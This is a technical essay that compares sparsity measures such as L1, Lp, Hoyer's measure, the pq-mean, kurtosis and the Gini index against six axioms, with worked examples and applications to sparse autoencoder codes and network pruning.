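L1 measures only total magnitude. Every vector of four magnitudes that sum to 9 has the same L1 norm, from the one-hot (0, 0, 0, 9) to the flat (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25), so transferring magnitude between entries never changes the sparsity score, −L1. Doubling every magnitude lowers the score from −9 to −18. Enlarging the 5 in (0, 1, 3, 5) to 20 lowers it to −24, although it should rise under the Bill Gates axiom. Similarly, (0, 0, 0, 20) scores −20, so it counts as less sparse than (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores −4.

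L1 satisfies Rising Tide because its score falls as the sum of the entries rises, whether or not the entries become more alike. Adding 1 to each of four entries lowers the score by 4, and so does adding 4 to the largest entry alone.

Dividing L1 by N gives the mean magnitude, which also satisfies Cloning and Babies. Pastor and colleagues test this version and again describe their result as a correction. They conclude that L1 is not a sparsity function, which seems right for both the sum and the mean.

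L1's dependence on scale is a practical problem for autoencoders because the scale of a code is partly arbitrary. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced the JumpReLU design, points out that scaling down the encoder and scaling up the decoder correspondingly can make L1 arbitrarily small. For example, halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction halves L1 without changing k or the reconstruction. One remedy is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder direction before summing.

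Another remedy is to fix the units in advance. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rescale each token's activation vector to a standard L2 norm and renormalise the decoder directions after every training step. Either remedy makes L1 more comparable between autoencoders, but L1 is still a total.

A code's L1 can therefore fall simply because its latents have become smaller. According to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), training with an L1 penalty makes latents systematically too small, without necessarily making the code sparser. Scoring codes by L1 would count this as an improvement. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) similarly criticizes norm penalties for acting on absolute magnitude when the aim is relative prominence.

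L1 still has a good record at finding sparse solutions because these searches compare only vectors that fit the same data. For example, if no negative entries are allowed, the solutions of c₁ + 2c₂ = 4 include (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), with L1 norms of 4, 3 and 2, and no solution has a norm below 2. L1 is linear here, so it reaches its minimum at an end of the line of solutions, where one entry is zero. Hurley and Rickard note that in most settings the L1 solution can show which entries are nonzero in the L0 solution. But this doesn't make L1 a good score for comparing codes that represent different tokens, because nothing fixes their overall scale.

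Pastor and colleagues try to give L1 a firmer basis with a theorem that, under linear constraints, minimising L1 is equivalent to maximising max-sparsity, which amounts to minimising L1 divided by the largest magnitude. This is not true in general. For example, if negative entries are allowed, the equations w₁ − 10w₂ = −10 and w₂ − w₃ = 2 have solutions (0, 1, −1) and (10, 2, 0). The first has the smallest possible L1 norm, 2, but its ratio is also 2, while the second has a ratio of 1.2.

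### Lp and concavity

Lp has the Robin Hood property when p is below 1. The curve x^p is then concave: it gets flatter as x grows, so moving a unit of magnitude from a large entry to a small one raises the small entry's term by more than it lowers the large one's. With p = 1/2, cutting the 5 to 4 lowers its square root by 0.24, while raising the 1 to 2 increases its square root by 0.41. The sum grows, so the score, which has a minus sign, falls. At p = 1 the two changes cancel out, which is why L1 fails. Above 1 the curve gets steeper as x grows, so transfers raise the score.

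L0 is the limit at the other end, since every nonzero term approaches 1 as p approaches 0 and the sum inside the brackets approaches k. Robin Hood therefore holds for every p between 0 and 1 but at neither end, and a transfer changes the sum only slightly when p is close to 0 or 1. In the example, the transfer raises the sum by 1.4% at p = 0.1, 3.6% at p = 0.5 and 1.2% at p = 0.9.

Lp satisfies Rising Tide because increasing every entry increases the sum. The preprint reaches the same conclusion, but its proof is invalid. The proof relies on the sum of (α + cᵢ)^p being larger than Nα^p plus the sum of cᵢ^p, which is impossible for p below 1. For example, adding 1 to each entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) with p = 1/2 gives 6.9 for the first quantity and 9.0 for the second.

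Lp fails the other four properties for much the same reasons as L1. It fails Scaling because doubling a vector doubles Lp, Bill Gates because enlarging the top entry lowers the score, and Babies because an appended zero adds nothing to the sum. It fails Cloning because appending a copy of the vector increases the sum, which quadruples Lp at p = 1/2. Averaging the terms instead of adding them fixes Cloning and Babies, leaving only Scaling and Bill Gates unsatisfied. The pq-mean satisfies those two by dividing one such average by another.

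### Smooth stand-ins for counting

Hurley and Rickard object to L0 partly because its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives an optimiser no direction to move in. (This is less of an obstacle than it was. JumpReLU autoencoders train on an L0 penalty with an approximate slope in place of the true one.) The preprint covers two smooth substitutes, and both replace the step from 0 to 1 with a curve:

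tanh measure: −Σ tanh((a·cᵢ)^b)
log measure: −Σ log(1 + cᵢ²)

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a large entry adds about 1, as it does to L0, and a very small one adds almost nothing. *Measuring Sparseness of Noisy Signals* (Karvanen and Cichocki, 2003) compared eight measures on three examples and recommended tanh functions for noisy data. The parameter a sets the magnitude at which an entry begins to count, so the measure has the same drawback as a threshold and fails Scaling. The preprint lists tanh as satisfying Robin Hood for any positive b, but its proof omits a factor from the derivative and holds only for b up to 1. With a = 1 and b = 2, moving 0.1 from the larger entry of (0.1, 0.5) to the smaller gives (0.2, 0.4) and lowers the tanh sum from 0.25 to 0.20, which raises the sparsity score when Robin Hood requires it to fall.

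The log measure has the same problem with small entries, which the preprint does identify in this case. Its curve bends upwards below a magnitude of 1 and flattens out above 1. The standard transfer from (0, 1, 3, 5) correctly lowers the score, but the small transfer from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) raises it. When all the entries in the second example are multiplied by ten, the transfer lowers the score, so even the direction of the change depends on the scale of the entries.

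### The case for L0

L0 has at most three of the six properties. It is still a reasonable score for a sparse autoencoder's codes, for reasons the properties don't cover.

The L0 count is exact for sparse autoencoder codes because the encoder outputs true zeros, so nobody has to choose a threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts a latent as firing when its value is above 0.

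L0 is also easy to interpret. An L0 of 34 means 34 active latents, whereas a tanh sum of 34 means little without the values of a and b. In the benchmark, the researchers know which features went into each sample. The average is 34 features per sample, so they can compare an autoencoder's mean L0 directly with that number.

L0 fails Robin Hood because it doesn't depend on magnitudes. This is a merit when someone has to inspect every nonzero entry, since looking up what a latent stands for takes the same effort whether its value is 0.02 or 5. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* looks for the latents behind a model's behaviour by comparing a clean input with a corrupted one across 425,984 latents in 26 layers. Only latents whose values differ between the two inputs can receive a nonzero score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example (2.5% to 7.3% of the total) from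 which to choose the top latents. The number of candidates depends on how many latents changed, regardless of the size of each change.

The argument is weaker if small entries can be skipped. Suppose one code has a latent at 9.1 and nine at 0.1, and another has ten latents at 1. Both have a k of 10 and an L1 norm of 10. Someone who must check every active latent has the same amount of work with either code. But someone who only needs to account for 90% of the total magnitude has to check one latent in the first code and nine in the second.

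## Ratios of norms: Hoyer's measure, the pq-mean and kurtosis

L1 and Lp fail Scaling because doubling every entry doubles the norm, but dividing one norm by another cancels the factor of two. For (0, 1, 3, 5), L1 is 9, L2 is √35 (about 5.92), and L1/L2 is 1.52. For (0, 2, 6, 10), both norms are twice as large and the ratio is still 1.52.

L1/L2 is lowest for a one-hot vector, where both norms equal the single nonzero entry and the ratio is 1. It is highest for a flat vector, where it equals √N. Since sparser vectors have lower ratios, a sparsity score has to invert or negate the ratio. Hoyer's measure and the simplest pq-mean both negate it. Kurtosis is also based on a ratio of norms, using L4 and L2.

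The table uses strict inequalities, with the usual exemptions for flat vectors under Rising Tide and one-hot vectors under Bill Gates.

| Score | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2/L1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer's measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | except for one-hot vectors |
| pq-mean, 0 < p ≤ 1 < q | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
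| kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| N × kurtosis | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### L2/L1 and Rising Tide

L2/L1 satisfies Robin Hood because a transfer lowers L2 without changing L1. For example, changing (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.598. The ratio fails Cloning because appending a copy of the vector doubles L1 but multiplies L2 by only √2. It fails Babies because appending a zero changes neither norm.

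Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Rising Tide, so Hurley and Rickard must be wrong to fail L2/L1 on it in their preprint. On their own test pair, the score falls as it should, from 0.657 for (1, 3, 5) to 0.637 for (1.5, 3.5, 5.5). Their proof starts from the right inequality but goes wrong in the algebra. If s₁ is the sum of the entries and s₂ the sum of their squares, the condition for the score to fall simplifies to

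s₁² < N·s₂

whatever constant is added. For (1, 3, 5), this means 81 < 105. The condition is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for every vector whose entries are not all equal. The preprint relies on the same inequality later to show that Hoyer's measure has Rising Tide. The two verdicts can't both be right, because Hoyer's measure is an increasing function of L2/L1 when the length is fixed.

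The abstract of Hurley and Rickard's journal article doesn't show whether they corrected this verdict, because it names only the measures that satisfy all six properties. L2/L1 would be left out either way, since it fails Cloning and Babies.

Rising Tide can be shown more simply with geometry. Dividing L1/L2 by √N gives the cosine of the angle between a vector and the flat vector (1, 1, 1, 1). For (0, 1, 3, 5), the cosine is 0.761 and the angle is 40.5 degrees. Adding 1 to every entry adds the flat vector, which turns the original vector towards it. The angle for the result, (1, 2, 4, 6), is 30.6 degrees. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* proves an equivalent statement in terms of distance. When a vector and the flat vector are both scaled to an L2 norm of 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cosine).

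The ratio also gives a turning point for the Bill Gates axiom. As one entry grows, the score starts to rise once that entry exceeds the sum of the other entries' squares divided by the sum of those entries. If the 1 in (0, 1, 3, 5) grows, the turning point is (9 + 25)/(3 + 5) = 4.25, so the smallest β that works is 3.25. The score therefore starts to rise while the growing entry is still smaller than the 5. The preprint's proof uses β = 9, which works but is much larger than necessary.

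### Stretching the ratio from 0 to 1

The lowest possible value of L2/L1 is 1/√N, which depends on the length. Hoyer's measure, which dates from 2004, puts both ends of the scale at fixed values. Since L1/L2 runs from 1 to √N, subtracting it from √N gives a quantity between 0 and √N − 1, and dividing by √N − 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

For (0, 1, 3, 5), √N is 2 and L1/L2 is 1.521, so the score is (2 − 1.521)/(2 − 1) = 0.479. Appending a copy of the vector doubles its length to 8 and raises L1/L2 to 2.151. The score falls to (2.828 − 2.151)/(2.828 − 1) = 0.370, which violates Cloning.

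The underlying quantity doesn't cause this failure. L1/(√N × L2), the cosine above, is 0.761 for both the vector and its clone, because the copy multiplies L1 by 2, √N by √2 and L2 by √2. The difference comes from the stretching, as another way of writing the formula shows:

Hoyer = (1 − cosine) / (1 − 1/√N)

The numerator is 0.239 for both vectors. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can reach at that length, which is 0.5 for four entries and 0.646 for eight. The clone gets a lower score because its denominator is larger.

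| Score | (0, 1, 3, 5) | copy appended | zero appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2/L1 | 0.657 | 0.465 | 0.657 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.479 | 0.370 | 0.578 |
| 1 − cosine | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.320 |
| kurtosis | 0.577 | 0.289 | 0.577 |
| N × kurtosis | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| required | | same | higher |

As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the failure to satisfy Cloning shrinks. With 16,384 entries, the denominator is 0.992, and appending a copy of the vector lowers the score by about 0.2%. This is why Hoyer's measure settled in Hurley and Rickard's experiment with growing samples. They note that it almost satisfies Cloning when N is large.

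### A fixed maximum conflicts with Babies

Hoyer's measure gives every one-hot vector a score of 1. Appending a zero to (0, 0, 0, 5) produces another one-hot vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 5), so the score stays at 1, although Babies requires it to rise. Hurley and Rickard overlook this case when they list Hoyer's measure as obviously satisfying Babies. The measure does satisfy Babies for any vector with at least two nonzero entries, because L1/L2 is then above 1 and appending a zero always raises the score.

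Any measure that gives one-hot vectors of all lengths the same score fails Babies, because appending a zero to a one-hot vector yields another one-hot vector. The shared score doesn't have to be 1, and Babies fails even if only one-hot vectors of two consecutive lengths share a score. Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies, so no measure with those three properties can have the same maximum at every length either.

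A fixed minimum is harmless, because a flat vector of length N is N copies of a single entry, and so Cloning and Scaling require all flat vectors to have the same score.

The preprint describes a range from 0 for the least sparse case to 1 for the most sparse case as useful, and states that the Gini index has this range. But the Gini index of a one-hot vector is 1 − 1/N, which approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it. The index must stay below 1 to satisfy Babies.

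Hoyer's measure can be defended on the grounds that a vector with one nonzero entry is as sparse as a vector can be, however many zeros it has. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to reject Babies for one-hot vectors, and with it Cloning. This is a better defence than exempting one-hot vectors from Babies because they are already exempt from Bill Gates. No measure with Scaling can satisfy Bill Gates on one-hot vectors, but several measures satisfy Babies on them.

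### The pq-mean

The pq-mean keeps the cosine's normalisation by length and allows other exponents. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, write it as a ratio of two power means:

pq-mean = −M_p / M_q, where M_p = ((c₁^p + … + c_N^p)/N)^(1/p)

M₁ is the ordinary average, and M₂ is the root mean square. With p = 1 and q = 2, the pq-mean is the cosine with a minus sign. The journal abstract of Hurley and Rickard gives the conditions as p ≤ 1 and q > 1, and a short argument shows that the measure then has all six properties:

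- Scaling holds because doubling the vector doubles both means.
- Cloning holds because a copy changes neither mean.
- Robin Hood holds because a transfer lowers M_q when q is above 1, while it raises M_p when p is below 1 and leaves it alone when p is 1. The ratio rises, and with the minus sign the score falls.

The other three properties follow from these. Babies is also easy to check directly, because appending a zero multiplies the ratio by (N/(N + 1)) to the power 1/p − 1/q. This factor is below 1 for every vector, including one-hot vectors.

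The exponent p must also be positive. At p = 0 the power mean becomes the geometric mean, which is zero for any vector that contains a zero. All such vectors would get the same top score, which would make the measure useless for sparse autoencoder codes. Cao and colleagues examine a measure of this kind, the smoothness index, which engineers use to detect faults in machinery. It is the geometric mean divided by the arithmetic mean. They list it as having only Scaling and Cloning, partly because they define it without a minus sign, so it falls as vectors become sparser. With the sign reversed, it would have all six properties on vectors without zeros.

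They also propose a family of measures built from sums and products of power means, and expect all of them to satisfy at least Scaling and Cloning. This is correct as long as the numerator and denominator contain the same number of factors. However, their four example measures first add a constant (0.065 in their tests) to every entry, which breaks Scaling again unless the constant scales with the signal.

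The exponents must also lie on opposite sides of 1, though one may equal 1. If both are below 1, a transfer from a larger entry to a smaller one raises both means, and M_q can rise by a larger proportion, which raises the pq-mean. For example, suppose a vector has entries 4 and 1 and twenty entries of 0.0001, with p = 0.25 and q = 0.5. Moving 1 from the 4 to the 1 raises the pq-mean from −0.0766 to −0.0760, but Robin Hood requires it to fall. If both exponents are above 1, as in kurtosis, a transfer lowers both means, and M_p can fall by a larger proportion, which also raises the pq-mean.

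### The PQ Index and pruning

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, define the PQ Index as

I = 1 − N^(1/q − 1/p) × Lp/Lq

This index is the pq-mean plus 1, so the two rank vectors identically. Adding 1 moves the score of a flat vector from −1 to 0. With p = 1 and q = 2, the index for (0, 1, 3, 5) is 0.239, the numerator of Hoyer's measure. A one-hot vector scores 1 − N^(1/q − 1/p), which with the same p and q is 0.5 for four entries and 0.992 for 16,384.

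Diao and colleagues introduce the index as the first norm-based measure with all six properties and describe the Gini index as the only one in the 2009 comparison. The Gini claim matches the preprint's result but overlooks the pq-mean in the journal article. They later acknowledge that Hurley and Rickard had already proved the result for p ≤ 1 < q, and that a similar formula with q = 2 appeared in 2005. Diao and colleagues add a proof that the exponents can't both be above 1 or both below it, and an application to neural networks. They also use q = 1 with p = 0.5, a pair that has all six properties but falls outside the range in the journal abstract.

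The application is pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting its smallest weights. Suppose someone keeps the r largest entries of a vector. Let η be the sum of the p-th powers of the deleted entries, divided by the same sum for the kept ones. A theorem in the article then gives a lower limit on r:

r ≥ N × (1 + η)^(−q/(q − p)) × (1 − I)^(pq/(q − p))

The N in front cancels the N inside the index, so for p = 1 and q = 2 the bound is r ≥ (L1/L2)²/(1 + η)². In (0, 1, 3, 5), keeping only the 3 and the 5 gives r = 2. The deleted magnitude is 1 and the kept magnitude is 8, so η is 1/8 and the bound is 1.83. If only the zero is deleted, η is 0 and the bound is 2.31, which correctly implies that at least three entries are nonzero.

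Their pruning algorithm trains the network, computes the index, deletes weights accordingly and then retrains the rest from their initial values. η has to be set before the algorithm selects the weights to delete, and the authors found 0 safe in their experiments. The theorem doesn't guarantee that 0 is safe. In a vector with one weight of 9.1 and nine of 0.1, the bound with η = 0 is 1.21, and the algorithm would delete eight of the ten weights. At η = 0 the theorem implies only that at least two weights are nonzero, when in fact all ten are. The eight deleted weights hold 8% of the total magnitude, and whether the network can do without them is an empirical question.

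On a small image classifier, with the weights of all layers pooled in one vector, the algorithm with p = 1 and q = 2 did about as well after ten rounds as the standard method did after about 25. The standard method deletes a fixed 20% of the remaining weights in each round. On a larger classifier, the algorithm with pooled weights could do worse than the standard methods once few weights remained, which the authors attribute to differences in scale between the layers. It did better than those methods when it pruned each layer or each neuron separately. The ratios in this section cancel only a scale factor that all entries share. If one group of entries is in larger units than another, the difference in units counts as concentration in every ratio.

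### Kurtosis

The preprint defines kurtosis as the sum of fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares. This is the ratio L4/L2 raised to the fourth power, so it ranks vectors of a fixed length in the same order as the pq-mean with p = 2 and q = 4. Both exponents are above 1, so a transfer lowers both L4 and L2, and whether kurtosis rises or falls depends on which norm falls proportionally more.

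Kurtosis gives the right result on the standard pair, where the transfer from (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) lowers it from 0.577 to 0.420. Hurley and Rickard therefore use the same small transfer as for the log measure, from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2), which raises kurtosis from 0.6565 to 0.6586. The 2 supplies 94% of the sum of fourth powers, so the transfer between the other two entries barely lowers the numerator. The denominator falls by a larger proportion, so the ratio rises.

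More precisely, a small transfer from a larger entry a to a smaller entry b raises kurtosis whenever

a² + ab + b² < (sum of fourth powers) / (sum of squares)

For (0, 1, 3, 5), the right-hand side is 707/35, or 20.2. A transfer from the 5 to the 1 gives 31 on the left, so kurtosis falls. A transfer from the 3 to the 1 gives 13, so kurtosis rises. For example, moving 0.5 from the 3 to the 1 gives (0, 1.5, 2.5, 5), which has a kurtosis of 0.596. The standard vector would therefore have exposed the failure if the preprint had used a different pair of entries. In a vector with one dominant entry, nearly every transfer among the remaining entries raises kurtosis when it should lower it, although kurtosis responds correctly to transfers of energy.

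Kurtosis fails Cloning and Babies for a more superficial reason, the lack of a factor of N. Appending a copy of the vector doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, which halves the score, while appending a zero changes nothing. Multiplying by N fixes both. The score is then 2.31 for (0, 1, 3, 5) and its clone, and 2.89 with a zero appended. This version is also closer to the usual statistical definition, which divides the average fourth power by the square of the average square. Cao and colleagues also use averages. With the factor of N, kurtosis has every property except Robin Hood, whereas the preprint lists only three.

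Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) encounter this failure while generalising Hoyer's measure in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*. Factor analysis explains many observed variables by a few hidden factors. Each factor has a vector of loadings, which measure how strongly it relates to each variable. A factor is easy to interpret if one loading is large and the rest are negligible. The authors find Hoyer's measure too sensitive to the negligible loadings. They report that it scores only about 0.7 when 95% of a vector's "mass" is in one entry.

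Whether this is true depends on what "mass" means. For a vector with one large entry and nine equal smaller ones, Hoyer's measure is 0.70 if the largest has 95% of the energy (the sum of squares), but 0.98 if it has 95% of the amplitude (the sum of absolute values). They propose replacing L1 and L2 in Hoyer's formula with L2 and L4, which raises the first score from 0.70 to 0.97. But at fixed length the new measure ranks vectors exactly as kurtosis does, so it also violates Robin Hood. The transfer in (0.3, 1, 2) should lower the score, but raises it from 0.649 to 0.652. This may be acceptable in factor analysis, where it doesn't matter how magnitude is divided among negligible loadings, but it would matter more for vectors with several medium-sized entries.

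### Hoyer's measure at a fixed length

If all the vectors being compared have the same length, Cloning and Babies no longer apply. L2/L1, Hoyer's measure and the PQ Index with p = 1 and q = 2 then rank the vectors in the same order, and all three have the four remaining properties. Hurley and Rickard therefore rate Hoyer's measure equal to the Gini index in this case. The three ratios differ only in scale, and Hoyer's is the easiest to read because it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the vector length.

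Hoyer's measure also has a more informative scale than kurtosis for moderately sparse vectors. The preprint's second experiment used vectors of ones and zeros. If such a vector has 100 entries, k of them ones, its kurtosis is 1/k and its Hoyer measure is (10 − √k)/9. The table rescales kurtosis to run from 0 to 1.

| Zeros among 100 entries | Hoyer's measure | Kurtosis, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
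| 50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

For sparse autoencoder codes, the useful part of Hoyer's scale is much narrower. With 16,384 latents, a code with 100 equally large active latents scores 0.929, and one with 50 scores 0.952. Halving the number of active latents raises the score by only 0.023, so results need at least three decimal places. The narrow range doesn't affect which code ranks higher.

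Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is riskier. A code with 50 equal active latents scores 0.952 in a dictionary of 16,384 and 0.976 in one of 65,536. Adding 49,152 unused latents raises the score slightly more than halving the number of active latents from 100 to 50. Hoyer's measure is therefore a sound way to rank the codes of one autoencoder, or of several with equal dictionaries, provided the latents are in comparable units. Its main advantage over L0 in this setting is that it satisfies Robin Hood, so among codes with 50 active latents, it gives a higher score to those in which a few latents hold most of the magnitude.

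## The Gini index

Hoyer's measure ranks vectors of the same length well, but it doesn't satisfy Cloning, so its scores for vectors of different lengths are hard to compare. The Gini index satisfies Cloning as well as Robin Hood and Scaling. The statistician Corrado Gini developed it in 1912 to measure inequality, building on a curve that the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905.

### From the Lorenz curve to a formula

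To draw the Lorenz curve of a vector, sort the entries from smallest to largest. Then plot the fraction of the total magnitude that the smallest entries hold against the fraction of the entries they make up. For (0, 1, 3, 5), the curve joins these points:

| Fraction of entries | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of total magnitude | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 |

If all the entries are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more a few entries dominate, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini index, G, is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. Since the area under the diagonal is one half, G is also 1 minus twice the area under the curve.

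Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, derive a formula by cutting the area under the curve into N vertical strips of width 1/N. In the example, the strips have average heights of 0, 0.056, 0.278 and 0.722. These add up to 1.056, so the area is a quarter of that, 0.264, and G is 1 − 2 × 0.264 = 0.472. In general, the strips add up to the formula that Hurley and Rickard use:

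G = 1 − 2 × Σ (c₍ᵢ₎ / L1) × (N − i + ½) / N

where c₍₁₎ is the smallest entry and c₍N₎ the largest.

The Lorenz curve also shows which vectors majorisation can rank. If one vector majorises another, its curve never rises above the other's. The curves of (0, 1, 3, 5) and (1, 1, 1, 6) cross, which is why the six properties don't determine which of the two is sparser. The Gini index ranks such pairs by the area under each curve.

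### Weights that depend on rank

The Gini index weights each entry by its rank, so unlike L0, L1 and Lp, it is not a sum of one function applied to every entry. In the formula above, the weights for four entries are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, from the smallest entry to the largest. Hurley and Rickard want smaller entries to have larger weights so that the large entries don't overwhelm them.

Collecting the terms gives a form that is easier to work with:

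G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × c₍ᵢ₎ / (N × L1)

For four entries, the weights are now −3, −1, 1 and 3. For (0, 1, 3, 5), the numerator is 0 − 1 + 3 + 15 = 17 and the denominator is 4 × 9 = 36, so the index is again 17/36 ≈ 0.472.

In this form, a Robin Hood transfer of α between two entries lowers the numerator by 2α times the difference in their ranks, provided the order of the entries stays the same. Moving 0.5 from the 5 to the 3 lowers G to 16/36, or 0.444. Moving 0.5 from the 5 to the 1, two ranks away, lowers it to 15/36, or 0.417. The difference in magnitude between the two entries matters only through their ranks, whereas in Hoyer's measure the same transfer has a larger effect when that difference is larger.

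Rank also determines when a growing entry starts to raise the Gini index G, as the Bill Gates property requires it eventually to do. Growth in an entry of rank i raises G when (2i − N − 1)/N exceeds G. With four entries, this fraction is 0.75 for the largest and 0.25 for the second largest. If the 1 in (0, 1, 3, 5) grows, G stays above 0.25, so it keeps falling until that entry passes 5 and becomes the largest. Hoyer's measure starts rising earlier, when the entry passes 4.25.

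### Short proofs of three properties

The numerator, 17, is also the sum of the differences between all pairs of entries: 1 + 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 + 2. This is true in general, because the entry of rank i is the larger one in i − 1 pairs and the smaller one in N − i pairs. So

G = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all pairs) / (N × L1)

Three properties follow quickly from this version.

- **Scaling.** Doubling every entry doubles the differences and L1, so the ratio stays the same.
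- **Robin Hood.** A transfer of α leaves N and L1 alone and narrows the gap between the two entries by 2α. For any third entry, the sum of its distances to the two can't grow. If it lies outside them, one distance gains α and the other loses α. If it lies between them, its distances already add up to the old gap, which is the most they can add up to afterwards. The numerator therefore falls by at least 2α.
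- **Cloning.** Appending a copy doubles both N and L1, so the denominator is four times as large. Each pair of entries turns into four pairs with the same difference, and an entry differs from its own copy by nothing. The numerator is therefore four times as large too.

The argument for Robin Hood also holds for transfers of exactly half the gap, which the printed definition excludes. Hurley and Rickard's proof is much longer because it tracks how every rank shifts when the two entries overtake others.

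Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Babies follow from these three. Rising Tide can also be shown directly, because adding a constant to every entry increases L1 without changing the differences between entries. For example, adding 1 to each entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) lowers G from 17/36 to 17/52, or 0.327. The preprint correctly concludes that the Gini index satisfies Rising Tide, but its proof is faulty. A stray factor of N leads to a final inequality that holds even for flat vectors, where it should fail because their score stays at 0 when a constant is added.

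### How zeros enter the index

The formula with pairs also separates the effect of the zeros from the effect of the nonzero entries. Let k be the number of nonzero entries and g the Gini index of those entries alone. The differences then come from three kinds of pairs:

- Two zeros differ by nothing.
- Two nonzero entries contribute, over all such pairs, g × k × L1, by the definition of g.
- A zero and a nonzero entry differ by the nonzero entry's magnitude. Each of the N − k zeros therefore contributes L1 in total.

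Adding these up and dividing by N × L1 gives

G = 1 − (k/N) × (1 − g)

In the example, the nonzero entries are (1, 3, 5). Their pairwise differences are 2, 4 and 2, so g is 8/27, or 0.296. With a density of 3/4, G is 1 − 0.75 × 0.704 = 0.472, as before. Hurley and Rickard use a special case of this identity in their proof of Babies, where adding one zero multiplies 1 − G by N/(N + 1).

When all the nonzero entries are equally large, g is 0 and G is 1 − k/N, the fraction of zeros. Unequal magnitudes raise G. A vector with a density of 1% therefore scores at least 0.99, whatever the magnitudes of its nonzero entries. The table illustrates this for a vector of 16,384 entries.

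| Nonzero entries | g | G |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.9939 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9969 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.9969 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.9985 |

All four scores are so close to 1 that they barely differ at two decimal places. The same entries in a longer vector would score even closer to 1. The second and third rows have exactly the same score, because raising g from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect as halving k.

G mostly reflects density when k varies proportionally more than 1 − g across the vectors being compared. If k varies tenfold and 1 − g only by a factor of two, G will rank the vectors largely by k. If k is the same for all of them, G ranks them entirely by g.

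The two factors can also change a lot while G barely changes. The weights from the four-sample signal, with magnitudes (4, 1, 0, 0), have a k of 2, a g of 0.3 and a G of 0.650. With a little noise they become (4.02, 0.99, 0.01, 0.02), which raises k to 4 and makes g and G both 0.645. The increase in g almost exactly offsets the increase in density, so noise that doubles L0 has little effect on the index.

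### Turning the index into a count

Multiplying 1 − G by the length of the vector removes the zeros altogether:

N(1 − G) = k(1 − g)

The right-hand side depends only on the nonzero entries, so appending zeros doesn't change it. It equals k when the nonzero entries are equally large and 1 for a one-hot vector. In between, it is one of several possible effective counts. For (0, 1, 3, 5), it is 4 × 0.528, or 2.11, while k is 3.

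Another way to calculate it is to sort the amplitude shares from largest to smallest, multiply them by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and add the products. For (0, 1, 3, 5), this gives (5 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 5)/9 = 19/9, which is again 2.11.

The discussion of L0 described two codes that each had ten active latents and an L1 norm of 10. The effective count distinguishes them. It is 10 for the code with all ten active latents at 1, and 1.9 for the code with one at 9.1 and the other nine at 0.1.

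However, the weights keep increasing from the largest entry to the smallest, so a long tail of small entries can dominate the count. Suppose one entry holds half of the total magnitude and 1,000 equal entries share the other half. The effective count is about 501, even though the largest entry is 1,000 times the size of any other. Someone who considers the tail negligible would want a count that gives it less weight.

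The negated effective count still satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling. It fails Cloning, because appending a copy of the vector doubles it, and Babies, because appending a zero leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by N therefore makes the Gini index an absolute measure instead of a relative one, just as −k is the absolute counterpart of −k/N.

### Versions that lose Cloning

Pastor and colleagues report that the Gini index fails Cloning, and present this as a correction of the preprint. Their result is right for their formula, but it doesn't apply to the one that Hurley and Rickard tested. Their index divides by N + 1 where the usual one divides by N, which amounts to multiplying the usual index G by N/(N + 1). For (0, 1, 3, 5), that gives 0.378 instead of 0.472. Appending a copy of the vector changes the factor from 4/5 to 8/9, so the score rises to 0.420.

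A common correction in statistics multiplies G by N/(N − 1) instead. The usual index is based on an average over all N² ordered pairs of entries, including the N pairs that match an entry with itself and so have a difference of zero. The correction leaves those N pairs out. This gives every one-hot vector a score of exactly 1, but it breaks Cloning in the opposite direction. In a cloned vector, the corrected average still includes the pairs formed by each entry and its copy, which also have a difference of zero, so the average falls.

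| Version | (0, 1, 3, 5) | copy appended | zero appended | (0, 0, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.578 | 0.750 |
| G × N/(N + 1) | 0.378 | 0.420 | 0.481 | 0.600 |
| G × N/(N − 1) | 0.630 | 0.540 | 0.722 | 1 |

All three versions rank vectors of the same length identically. The corrected version also fails Babies for one-hot vectors, as any measure with a fixed maximum must.

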